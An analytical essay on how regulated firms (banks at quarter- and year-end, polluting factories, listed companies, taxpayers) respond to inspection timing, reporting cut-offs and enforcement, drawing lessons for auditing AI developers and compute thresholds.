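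The revised *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* uses its estimates to model different inspection schedules. In the model, making inspections unpredictable produces as much additional effort as carrying out 10% more of them, and the regulator loses little information about quality. For a nursing home inspected once a year, 10% more would mean one extra visit per decade. The gain is modest compared with the one in the filter example, where the developer initially knew the exact month and could change its conduct with no effort. Nursing homes already face some uncertainty, and they can't hire and dismiss nurses as quickly as an engineer can change a setting. The benefit for AI audits could be larger where conduct is easy to reverse, but nobody has measured it.

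According to the revised *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, inspection ratings probably don't reflect a nursing home's absolute quality, because homes improve for inspections, but they still predict which homes are better than others. An AI audit on a known date could likewise identify the more careful developers even if it made all of them look safer than they are. That might be enough for a customer choosing between two developers, but a regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough to release would need to know how the developer behaves during the rest of the year.

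## Bank balance sheets on reporting dates

Banking is the closest parallel to compute thresholds. Bank supervisors often rely on a single figure, which the bank calculates itself for a date it knows in advance, and stricter rules apply if the figure is above a cut-off. Similarly, an AI developer counts its own operations, and new duties begin at 10^25 or 10^26. Hospital and nursing home inspectors, by contrast, judge many things at once. Bank supervisors also have data from between the reporting dates, so researchers can see how large a bank is when the figure doesn't count.

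### Short-term borrowing at quarter-end

A bank's *capital* is roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything. The *leverage ratio* is this capital divided by the bank's total exposures, which are mostly its assets. A bank with €40 billion in capital and €1,000 billion in exposures has a leverage ratio of 4%. It can increase the ratio by raising more capital, which is expensive, or by reducing its exposures.

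A bank can shrink its balance sheet quickly by cutting back on *repo* (repurchase agreements). In a repo, a dealer sells securities for cash and promises to buy them back at a slightly higher price, which works like a secured loan. Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, gives the example of a dealer that borrows $10 million overnight at 2% a year, hands over Treasury notes worth about $10.1 million, and repays $10,000,556 the next day. Many banks borrow this way just to lend the cash to clients such as hedge funds, which adds to the banks' assets but not to their capital. Most repos last one business day (European Central Bank [ECB], 2023), so a bank can let them lapse just before a reporting date and start new ones just after.

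Suppose the bank with a 4% ratio normally has €100 billion of these loans and drops them for the last five days of the quarter. If the regulator looks only at the last day, the bank reports exposures of €900 billion and a ratio of 4.4%. If the regulator averages exposures over all 90 days, they come to €994 billion and the ratio is 4.02%, so the bank has given up five days of business to raise its ratio by only 0.02 percentage points.

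According to *Regulatory Incentives and Quarter-End Dynamics in the Repo Market*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, banks based in the euro area, Switzerland and Japan report their leverage ratio as of the last day of the quarter. American and British banks report most of its components as averages of daily values. Researchers can therefore compare banks that trade in the same market on the same day but have different incentives to shrink their balance sheets.

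Munyan made this comparison for the US Office of Financial Research, part of the Treasury. He had confidential daily records from July 2008 to July 2014 for the part of the American repo market in which two large custodian banks handle the trades. Most of this period came before the international leverage ratio took effect, but reporting rules already required American banks to report quarterly averages as well as quarter-end figures, while foreign banks reported only quarter-end figures.

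| Dealers owned by | Usual borrowing | Change on last day of quarter | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| European banks | $856 billion | −$151 billion | −18% |
| Japanese banks | $43 billion | −$9 billion | −20% |
| American banks | $725 billion | −$11 billion, not statistically significant | −2% |
| Whole market, including other dealers | $1,749 billion | −$169 billion | −10% |

European dealers cut their borrowing at the end of all 24 quarters, while American dealers' borrowing rose at the end of 13 and fell at the end of 11. The European decline had reached $48 billion by the fifth-to-last trading day of the quarter. It then grew further before narrowing to $62 billion on the first day of the new quarter. European dealers did not cut their borrowing at month-ends within a quarter, when they had nothing to report.

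The evidence suggests that repo fell because dealers wanted less cash, rather than because lenders such as money market funds had less to offer. Munyan found that investors' withdrawals from these funds at the end of each quarter were less than a tenth as large as the drop in repo. The funds were also left with nearly $20 billion that they could not invest, and foreign dealers did not have to pay more to borrow.

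European dealers also cut their borrowing more if their parent bank had less capital. For each additional percentage point in the parent's capital ratio the previous quarter, the drop on the last day was about $755 million smaller. Almost all of the market-wide decline was in borrowing against safe securities such as Treasuries, which dealers can easily sell and buy back.

Munyan accepts that differences between American and European banks other than their reporting rules may have contributed. Later research found the same contrast under the leverage ratio itself. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), which concerns global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), summarises two such studies. Aldasoro and colleagues found that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks in places that require daily averages. Bassi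 and colleagues estimated that EU banks' repo volumes fell by about 12.5% in the days before a quarter-end, and by 25% before the end of the year. The leverage ratio alone doesn't explain why the fall is so much larger in December, since banks report it every quarter.

### A year-end score with cut-offs

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, scores the largest banks every year on how much damage their failure could do to the world's financial system. It uses 13 indicators, including a bank's size, its lending to other financial firms and its derivatives. For each indicator, the Committee calculates the bank's share of the total across a sample of about 75 large banks. The score is the weighted average of these shares, in basis points (hundredths of a percent).

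A bank that scores 130 or more generally becomes a global systemically important bank. It must then hold extra capital equal to 1% of its *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which riskier assets count for more. This surcharge rises to 1.5% at a score of 230, 2% at 330, 2.5% at 430 and 3.5% at 530. Its phase-in began in 2016. A few indicators count activity over the whole year, but most measure the bank on the last day of its financial year.

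Suppose a bank has 5% (500 basis points) of the world's over-the-counter derivatives, contracts that two parties agree directly instead of through an exchange. Derivatives make up one fifteenth of the score, so they contribute 33.3 points. If everything else adds 200 points, the bank scores 233.3, just above a cut-off, and its surcharge is 1.5%. If it cuts its derivatives by 15% for the last week of December, its score falls to about 228.5 and its surcharge to 1%. With risk-weighted assets of €500 billion, it needs €2.5 billion less capital. If capital costs five percentage points a year more than debt, the bank saves €125 million a year.

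The score is relative, so one bank's cut raises the scores of the others. If every other bank in the example cut its derivatives by 15% and this one made no cut, its share would rise from 5% to 5.8% and its score to about 239. A bank with the same share of derivatives and a score of 226 without window dressing would end up above 230 without having grown. Window dressing by some banks can therefore push others to do the same.

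Economists at the ECB were among the first to look for this behaviour. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019), in *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, found that systemically important banks reduce a range of activities at year-end, which lowers their capital requirements. The effect was stronger for banks that had more to gain and for banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust.

Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, examined whether the cuts were large enough to change how regulators treated EU banks. They compared official year-end scores with their own estimates for neighbouring quarter-ends. According to Naylor and colleagues' summary of a later version of the study, up to 13 banks had lower capital requirements between 2014 and 2020 than they otherwise would have had, and three of them avoided being designated. Garcia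 and colleagues report that the banks mainly cut derivatives and their dealings with other financial firms.

Clients trade less over the holidays, and several other rules and taxes also use year-end figures, so a fall in December doesn't prove that banks were trying to lower their scores. To separate these causes, Naylor and colleagues used confidential quarterly data on 70 banks from 2010 to 2022, including years before the surcharge existed. They compared 15 banks that were usually within 40 points below a cut-off with 55 that were above one or far away. They grouped banks by their official scores, so a bank that regularly trimmed its score from 233 to 228 would be in the first group.

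Before 2016, both groups reported about 5% fewer derivatives at year-end than in the neighbouring quarters. By 2019, the dip had grown to more than 20% among banks just below a cut-off but had hardly changed in the other group. After adjusting for size, business model, capital and country, Naylor and colleagues attribute a dip of about eight percentage points to the scoring system. They estimate this at roughly €30 trillion in contracts at face value, or about half of the total year-end decline.

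That amount may be too high, because the formula printed in the paper adds the fall before year-end to the rebound afterwards, so a 10% dip counts as 20%. If Naylor and colleagues calculated their results this way, the true figure is closer to €15 trillion, although the difference between the two groups remains. That difference was no longer statistically significant in 2020 and 2021. For repo, their estimate was larger, at 13 percentage points, but only marginally significant, so they treat it with caution.

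As with American air monitors, the size of the effect varied widely. By the same measure, the year-end dip since 2016 was 9% across all banks but 22% among ten banks that traded heavily, had the most to lose from a higher score and were usually just below a cut-off. Banks just above a cut-off tended to have smaller dips. Naylor and colleagues suggest that these banks expected supervisors, who can overrule the score, to move them back above the cut-off if they fell below it.

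Pliszka and Schlam (2025), in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, found much the same in a global sample. Systemically important banks cut their year-end exposures by about twice as much as other banks and reversed the cuts early in the next year. The pattern was strongest near the cut-offs and among banks with high surcharges.

GFMA, IIF and ISDA, which represent banks and derivatives dealers, told the Basel Committee that its evidence of window dressing was not robust. Their criticism is fair for the simple year-end dips, which holidays or other rules could explain. But these causes affect banks on both sides of a cut-off, so they probably don't explain why the dip was larger for banks just below the cut-offs, and only after the surcharge began.

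### Averaging as a remedy

The Basel Committee called window dressing "unacceptable" in 2018. A year later it required banks to publish daily averages for repo and similar transactions alongside their quarter-end leverage figures. The scores continued to depend on year-end values. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024), a consultation paper, proposed replacing these with averages over the year. The Committee asked for views on daily, month-end and quarter-end averages but leaned towards daily ones. For the bank in the example, which cuts its derivatives by 15% in the last week of December, the choice matters:

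| Measurement of derivatives | Score | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | 228.5 | 1% |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 232.1 | 1.5% |
| Average of twelve month-ends | 232.9 | 1.5% |
| Average of all working days | 233.2 | 1.5% |

The bank could still lower its score to 228.5 under quarter-end averaging by making the same cut four times a year. To get that score under daily averaging, it would have to hold 15% fewer derivatives all year, and the score would then be accurate.

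Daily averages also cost more to produce, and banks can't easily value some assets every day. The Basel Committee considered allowing less frequent averages for those assets, but warned that banks might then shift their window dressing to them. Each bank would calculate and submit its own daily average, but not the daily figures behind it, along with less frequent averages as a quality check. Averaging removes most of the benefit of a well-timed cut, but a supervisor still has to check whether the reported average is true.

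The Basel Committee proposed to start on 1 January 2027, after a transitional year in which banks would report both kinds of figures. On 16 October 2026, it published the final amendments against window dressing and opened a consultation on the rest of the scoring method (Basel Committee, 2026). Basel standards don't bind banks until national regulators put them into their own rules. In the United States, which has its own version of the score, the Federal Reserve proposed in March 2026 to use averages for several indicators that it now measures on a single date each year. On 2 December, Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, still wrote that the Federal Reserve's reforms "could" narrow the gap between American and international surcharges.

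It is too early to know how averaging will affect the scores. The best evidence that it works comes from the repo market, where banks measured on daily averages shrink less than banks measured on one day. American banks hardly changed their repo borrowing at quarter-end in Munyan's data, but in the data of Naylor and colleagues they made large year-end cuts in derivatives, which count towards their scores on a single date. Although the two studies cover different years and products, they suggest that American banks respond to how regulators measure them and are not simply less inclined to window-dress.

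The 2019 change to the leverage figures is a poor test because banks still had good reasons to cut repo at year-end. They continued to publish quarter-end figures, and their scores still depended on the last day of the year. In the ECB's data on 22 large banks up to June 2023, repo still fell sharply at year-end.

Averaging one figure also doesn't stop banks from adjusting others. The Federal Reserve (2025) observed that both American and foreign dealers moved some of their repo lending to a central clearing house around quarter-ends in 2023 and 2024. This lets them offset some of their lending against their borrowing and report a smaller balance sheet. American dealers have little reason to do this for a ratio averaged over the whole quarter, so they may be responding to other measures that still use a single day.

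### Why training compute is different

Averaging would make no sense for the compute used on a model, because that total only goes up, whereas a bank's balance sheet can shrink for a day and grow back. The Basel Committee likewise left payments and trading volume out of its averaging, because banks already add these up over the whole year.

A developer can still influence how much compute it counts and when the rules apply to it. It can leave work whose legal status is unclear, such as generating synthetic data, out of the count, or plan a training run to stop just short of the threshold. Release dates are easier to change than compute. A provider that put a model on the EU market on 1 August 2025 had two years to bring it into compliance, while one that waited a day had to comply immediately. The American laws also depend on revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a developer with revenue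 close to $500 million could try to delay a large contract from December to January.

Developers close to a compute threshold can also aim more precisely than banks. A bank doesn't know its final score until the other banks have reported, and Naylor and colleagues found that the banks that cut the most seemed to leave themselves a safety margin. A developer knows in advance that the threshold is 10^25 and can stop at 9.9 × 10^24.

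This behaviour would be harder to detect among AI developers than among banks. Bank supervisors collect data from many banks below the cut-off for a surcharge, and only 24 of the 70 banks in Naylor's sample were ever designated as systemically important. A developer that stays below a compute threshold generally doesn't have to report its compute, so a regulator has no comparable record of the models that came close.

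## Enforcement records and disclosure in pollution control and securities markets

Banks near a cut-off must report a figure and can only influence what it is. A company that discovers it has broken a rule has more freedom, because it can stay silent and the regulator may never find out. If tighter enforcement makes companies more candid, those the regulator watches closely should report their own violations more often. Researchers have tested this with American pollution records and with data from securities markets.

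Studies of pollution control and securities markets measure three properties of disclosure. *Quantity* is whether a firm discloses and how much. *Accuracy* is whether the disclosure is true. *Usefulness* is whether a reader learns anything worth acting on. For example, a factory that truthfully reports fifty missing labels has made a disclosure that is high in quantity and accuracy but low in usefulness.

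### Factories that report themselves

Under its Audit Policy, the EPA has offered lower penalties since December 1995 to facilities that report their own violations. One part of a penalty takes back the money the facility saved by breaking the rule, and the other part punishes it. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) lists the conditions for avoiding all of the punitive part. The facility must report the violation within 21 days of discovering it, normally correct it within 60 days, and come forward before anyone announces an inspection. The violation must not have caused serious harm or repeated a recent one. If the facility found the problem by chance instead of through a systematic audit, the EPA waives only 75% of the punitive part.

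Suppose a factory saves $40,000 by skipping several months of laboratory tests, and the punitive part of the penalty would be $200,000. If the factory confesses, it pays the $40,000 but not the $200,000. The models of self-reporting require that the discount not encourage violations, and here it doesn't, because the factory gains nothing by skipping the tests. The condition about announced inspections also stops a factory from waiting to confess until it knows an inspector is coming, although one that can guess the date may still confess the week before.

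*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) reports that nearly 3,500 facilities used the policy between 1997 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to use it if regulators had been paying attention to them. *Coerced Confessions* (Toffel, 2008), a study with the legal scholar Jodi Short, linked self-reporting to more inspections and more enforcement actions. Similarly, Stafford found that hazardous waste facilities that inspectors visited frequently were more likely to disclose than those with a low chance of a visit.

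These studies measure how much facilities disclose, but they don't prove that inspections caused the disclosure. Inspectors return to facilities with bad records, which probably have more violations to report, so these facilities might disclose more even if inspections had no effect on their candour. Researchers can compare facilities with similar records, but outsiders don't know how many violations a facility has found and not reported. Incident reports from AI developers will raise the same difficulty, since a developer that files many may be unusually careless or unusually honest.

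*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* (Stretesky, 2006) found no evidence that inspections and enforcement actions made companies more likely to report themselves under the policy. It used a case-control design, comparing 551 companies that had reported themselves with companies that hadn't. Toffel and Short, however, cite earlier work by Stretesky and a co-author among the studies that link self-reporting to more enforcement. The unit of analysis may explain part of the disagreement. A company with forty plants might report violations at the one plant inspectors have just visited, and a comparison of whole companies could easily miss that. On balance, the evidence favours some effect of inspections on the facilities that receive them, but that evidence is weaker than the title *Coerced Confessions* suggests.

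The type of enforcement may matter too. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* describes Short's research on hundreds of facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Those that promised to police themselves complied better under certain conditions, and monitoring them worked better than issuing warnings. Short's research concerned compliance rather than disclosure, but if disclosure responds the same way, California's approach of threatening lawsuits without sending anyone to check would get less disclosure from developers than regular requests for information.

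### What the factories confessed to

The EPA considered the number of self-reports a success. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, questioned that claim by comparing the violations disclosed in cases filed under the policy from 1994 to 1999 with those that EPA staff detected. According to Stafford's summary, more than 90% of the disclosed violations were faults in reporting and record-keeping, and the typical one was relatively minor. So the number of disclosures had risen, but they were of limited use to a regulator looking for serious pollution.

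The design of the discount may explain this. The EPA still collects whatever the facility saved, so reporting a violation reduces the bill by a larger share when the violation saved little. A plant that saved $2 million by not installing a filter, and faces a further $200,000 penalty, reduces its bill by only 9% if it reports the violation. A plant that saved $500 by not filing a form, and faces a further $10,000 penalty, reduces its bill by 95%. Serious violations can also be expensive to find, which gives a facility another reason not to look for them.

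Pfaff and Sanchirico also considered a less innocent explanation, that facilities might confess to small violations as "red herrings" to keep inspectors away from larger ones. Suppose a plant has a hidden leak that would cost it $1 million if an inspector found it. If confessing to missing labels lowers the yearly chance of an inspection from 30% to 25%, the confession saves the plant an average of $50,000 a year.

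In 2008, the EPA described many of the reported violations as minor paperwork problems, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Is EPA's Get Out of Jail Free Program Working?* (2008), though some cases had involved serious violations and multimillion-dollar fines. To get reports about real damage to health and the environment, the agency began to encourage companies to audit facilities they had recently acquired, which makes sense because a new owner can blame the previous one.

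Paperwork matters more in AI regulation because the new laws mostly require reports. Publishing a report two days late and leaving out a dangerous test result are both reporting faults, so a regulator that only counts admissions would treat them as equal.

### Whether a confession predicted better conduct

If facilities confessed to distract regulators, those that confessed should have had no fewer accidents afterwards than similar facilities that stayed silent. Toffel and Short tested this with a *difference-in-differences* comparison, which compares how much two groups changed rather than their levels. Suppose facilities that confess have 1.7 accidental releases of toxic chemicals a year beforehand and 1.2 afterwards. Some of that drop of 0.5 may reflect a general decline in accidents. If similar facilities that didn't confess went from 1.7 to 1.55 over the same years, the general trend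 accounts for 0.15, and the remaining 0.35 is the estimated effect of whatever changed at the facilities that confessed. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount had nobody confessed.

That assumption is doubtful if facilities report their own violations after an unusually bad year, because the next year would probably have been better anyway. Toffel and Short therefore matched each self-reporting facility with non-reporting facilities in the same industry that had exactly the same number of inspections and violations, and the same enforcement record, in each of the two preceding years. The resulting sample had 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had self-reported. Before the self-reports, accidental releases and inspections had followed similar trends in both groups.

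After confessing, facilities had 20% fewer accidental releases than the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year. Regulators also inspected them 17% less often. The EPA had never promised fewer inspections, and its staff disagreed about how to view a confession. One inspector told the researchers that she would be less suspicious of a facility that confessed, while another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes mistakes in one area probably makes them in others.

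The average hides a difference between facilities with and without recent violations or enforcement actions:

| Record in the year of confession and the two years before | Change in accidental releases | Change in inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | −23% | −23% |
| At least one violation or enforcement action | −7%, not statistically significant | No significant change |

Confessions predicted better performance at facilities with a clean record. They gave regulators little information about other facilities, and regulators apparently didn't reward those facilities for confessing. The difference in accidental releases between the two groups is only marginally significant, so the evidence doesn't show that confessions from badly run facilities are worthless.

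Stafford found the opposite pattern in inspections. In her hazardous waste data, facilities that disclosed also faced fewer inspections later, but those with poor records benefited more than those with good ones. She concluded that facilities may be able to disclose strategically to reduce future enforcement. Her study covered different rules and a shorter period, but neither difference obviously explains the conflicting results. An AI regulator that plans to be more lenient with developers that report their own failures can't rely on either result to decide which developers deserve leniency.

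The accident figures also come from the facilities, which report their toxic releases to a public inventory each year. A facility has to report a burst tank whether or not an inspector visits. Recorded violations would have been a poor measure, because fewer inspections find fewer violations even if conduct stays the same. But a facility that wanted to appear reformed could also have under-reported its releases. The opposite error is at least as likely, because a facility that has just started auditing itself would probably notice more spills than before. The real improvement would then be larger than 20%.

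Matching also can't account for every difference between facilities. If a new plant manager discloses old violations and also repairs old tanks, disclosure predicts fewer accidents without causing the reduction. That is enough for a regulator choosing where to send inspectors, but it doesn't show that persuading more facilities to disclose would prevent accidents. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short 2011), the published version of the study, reports that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance, and concludes that the lighter enforcement they received was warranted.

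### Fewer admissions under formal sanctions

Listed companies can also disclose past wrongdoing by restating their earnings, which means publicly correcting profits they reported earlier. Pfarrer and co-authors studied more than 2,500 public companies over eight years, 170 of which did so voluntarily. Informal social pressure from other firms in the same industry made companies more likely to come forward, while formal sanctions from regulators made them less likely to. The strength of both effects depended on the company's status.

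Restatements, like Audit Policy confessions, measure how much companies disclose, but here formal enforcement was associated with less disclosure. The consequences of confessing may explain the difference. The Audit Policy waives most or all of the punishment, whereas a restatement makes it public that the old accounts were wrong and exposes the company to shareholder lawsuits. When a regulator punishes other companies in an industry, it raises the expected penalty for staying silent, but it also reminds managers what an admission can lead to.

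This explanation makes the result sound more certain than it is. Researchers can observe only the wrongdoing that somebody discloses or discovers, and regulators may concentrate sanctions on industries where managers are more determined to hide it. Still, peer influence could matter among AI developers, because there are few large ones and they read each other's reports. If one developer publishes a full account of a failed safeguard, its competitors may find it harder to say nothing about their own failed safeguards.

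### The same accounting rules with and without new enforcement

Enforcement can also change how useful a compulsory report is to its readers. In 2005, the EU began requiring most listed companies to prepare their group accounts under International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a common set of accounting rules that many other countries introduced around the same time. The EU regulation required member states to take appropriate measures to ensure compliance, but didn't specify which. Some countries tightened enforcement when the new rules took effect, while others left it unchanged.

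Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, used this variation to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of enforcing them. They collected data on 56 countries from 2001 to 2009 and asked securities regulators, PricewaterhouseCoopers partners and some academics when enforcement had changed substantially. Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom had substantially changed enforcement when they switched to IFRS. (Norway isn't in the EU but applies its securities rules.) All five began to review companies' accounts proactively for the first time, choosing them by risk and at random. Some also created new agencies, raised penalties or gave supervisors more resources.

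The outcome was *market liquidity*, or how cheaply investors can trade a share. If investors can buy a share at €10.05 and sell it at €9.95, buying and reselling costs them about 1%. Dealers widen the gap between the two prices when they fear a trader knows something they don't, so it should narrow when company accounts reveal more. Liquidity responds quickly, whereas the quality of a company's earnings figures takes years to change and is hard to link to a particular reform.

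| Companies | New accounting rules? | Stricter enforcement? | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the five countries | Yes | Yes, at the same time | Up 18–23% |
| In other EU countries | Yes | No | Little or no gain |
| In the five countries, already using IFRS by choice | Few or none | Yes | Up |
| In countries without new enforcement, already using IFRS by choice | Few or none | No | No gain |
| In Sweden, Hong Kong and Turkey | Already in force | Yes, later | Up |
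| In Japan | No | Yes | Up |

The gain in the five countries reduced trading costs by an average of $0.35 million to $1.5 million a year per company. The 2005 requirement changed little about how companies that had already chosen IFRS kept their accounts, yet their shares became more liquid, but only where enforcement was tightened. Japan's experience suggests that enforcement can improve liquidity even without a switch to IFRS.

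Other EU reforms could have produced the gain. A timeline by Leuz (2015) shows that directives on market abuse, company prospectuses, takeovers, transparency and investment services arrived within a few years of IFRS. Christensen and colleagues partly addressed this by using differences in companies' accounting years, and the gain remained. A company whose year ended in December 2005 published its first compulsory IFRS accounts in early 2006, while one in the same country whose year ended in June did so about six months later. A new directive would have affected both companies' shares in the same quarter, so it can't explain a gain that follows each company's own reporting date.

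Countries whose regulators were as good as those in the five countries, but whose enforcement did not change, gained significantly less, and the ones outside the EU gained nothing around the switch to IFRS. So IFRS and competent regulators alone don't seem to explain the five countries' gains.

In *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, a published discussion of the study, Barth and Israeli (2013) read the same evidence as pointing to both enforcement and the new accounting rules. One of the study's own results is compatible with this reading. Christensen and colleagues found no gain in liquidity around the enforcement changes for local companies that had not adopted IFRS. Enforcement may help only in combination with good accounting rules, or the new enforcers may have concentrated on companies that used IFRS, as anecdotal evidence suggested. Japan's gain fits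 the second explanation better, but it is a single country.

Christensen and colleagues are cautious about how much of the gain they attribute to enforcement. They concede that judging which enforcement changes were substantial is partly subjective, and that countries that tightened enforcement may also have changed other things, such as the regulation of auditors. They are more confident about the new accounting rules, which they consider unlikely to be an important cause.

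The study uses investors' trading to measure how useful they found companies' accounts. It doesn't measure how much companies disclosed or whether the accounts were true, so investors may simply have trusted the accounts more because they knew that someone might review them. That trust would still matter for AI, because a hospital choosing a model has little use for a developer's test results if it has no reason to believe them.

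The EU's AI rules followed a similar sequence, with duties from August 2025 and enforcement powers a year later. If the pattern matched that of the EU countries that changed only their accounting rules, the reports from that first year would have been little more useful to readers than what developers had published voluntarily. But the analogy is imperfect in two ways. First, companies in those countries already had to publish accounts under national rules, some very close to IFRS, so the switch often changed little. The AI Act required documents that many developers might not have produced otherwise, and even an unenforced duty can greatly increase the amount disclosed when almost nothing was disclosed before. Second, those countries already had courts and regulators that could punish false accounts, whereas the AI Office could not yet fine anyone. The accounting evidence compares more enforcement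 with less, so we can't infer from it how developers behave when there are no fines at all.

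## Randomised trials of audit threats, inspections and auditors' incentives

The countries that tightened enforcement of their accounting rules chose to do so, and they may have differed from other countries in ways nobody recorded. A *randomised trial* assigns the stricter regime by chance, so if the groups are large enough, a later difference between them is probably due to the regime. Researchers have run such trials with factories in India and taxpayers in Denmark and Minnesota.

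### Auditors whom the factory doesn't choose

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to file a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, an auditor who files false reports can lose their licence, and a factory that files nothing can lose its water and electricity.

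Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told them the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements they reported.

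The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The researchers assigned each factory under the new rules an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the chance of these *back-checks* but got no notice of the visits. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

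Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of factories still under the old rules, without telling the auditors that this might happen. Boilers there may emit at most 150 milligrams of particulate matter per cubic metre. Auditors reported 7% of factories above that limit, but the engineers found 59%. Auditors also reported 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found 19% in that range.

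If factories had cleaned up just enough to pass, the engineers would have found the same cluster below the limit. They found more very clean factories than the auditors did. An auditor who invents a reading has no reason to make it especially low, and one just inside the limit is less likely to attract attention.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
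| The same, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| All pollutants: average understatement, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the result isn't explained by better auditors being drawn to the better-paid work.

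In this market, the known audit date mattered much less than who paid the auditor and whether anyone checked the auditor's work. Factories and auditors agreed the dates of visits in advance under both sets of rules, while back-checks came unannounced. Part of the gap between the audit and back-check readings could therefore have come from factories switching on filters or running boilers more gently for the audit, instead of from auditors lying. But if such preparation had caused most of the gap, the gap should have survived the new rules, since factories still knew the date and had more reason to prepare for an honest auditor. Instead, it shrank to about five percentage points under those rules.

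Some factories also polluted less once auditors reported honestly. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. Capping the few most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

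The Board's penalties probably explain why. When its inspectors found a factory at less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases. At more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Even if a small violation was reported truthfully, the factory was unlikely to face these penalties, so it had little reason to clean up.

The trial tested the new rules as a package, and its sample was too small to test each part separately. It therefore doesn't show whether random assignment would work without back-checks, or back-checks without central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more but not supervised could take the extra money without doing better audits, and one whom the factory can still dismiss gains from a reputation for leniency. There is some separate evidence on the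 accuracy bonus. When it started, reported pollution under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories, interrupting a steady decline. But the bonus started for all auditors under the new rules at the same time, so something else that changed that winter could have contributed.

The reform did not significantly increase the share of factories that filed audits. In each of the two years, about 30% of factories under the new rules filed none. Some had closed or disputed that the law applied to them. Duflo and colleagues also suspect that especially dirty factories did not file under the old rules. Changing the auditors' incentives made audits more accurate, but it could do so only for factories that filed them.

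### Twice as many inspections

The Board also sends its own inspectors. To test whether more visits would help, the same researchers doubled the inspection rate for a random group of factories (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Compliance rose only slightly.

The treatment added inspections and gave inspectors no say in where the extra ones went. The result might mean that inspections don't deter pollution, or that these inspections went to the wrong factories. The random visits did find fewer extreme violators than the visits the Board chose itself.

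To separate the two explanations, Duflo and colleagues used the trial to estimate a model of a regulator that gets a rough signal of how dirty each factory is and sends its inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. They found that the Board targeted its visits heavily. Half of the factories received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, inspections assigned by the Board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

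Suppose 10 of 100 factories are extreme polluters, and only they face penalties large enough to change their behaviour. An inspector who chooses factories at random will visit an extreme polluter on about one visit in ten. An inspector who uses complaints and past pollution readings might do so on three visits in ten, and would change behaviour three times as often. Visits to the other factories may still help keep clean factories clean, but they change little in the short run.

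The factor of three depends on the model, because the trial did not compare the two kinds of extra inspection directly. The Board's information was also poor, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

None of this contradicts the case for unpredictable audits, because that case is about when inspections happen and the Gujarat trial randomised which factories were inspected. A regulator can choose to inspect the firm it finds most suspicious without revealing the date in advance.

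### What Danish taxpayers reported

Factories can change how much they pollute as well as what they report. Tax trials come closer to isolating changes in reporting, because taxpayers have already earned most of the year's income when they fill in their returns. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial with a representative sample of Danish taxpayers. The sample contained 42,784 people, according to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

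In the working-paper version, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) found that people who had been audited later reported substantially more of the income that only they could report. The letters also had a significant effect, which was larger when they stated a higher probability of an audit. People seem to have responded to the audit rate much as Becker's condition assumes, and to have raised their estimate of it after being audited.

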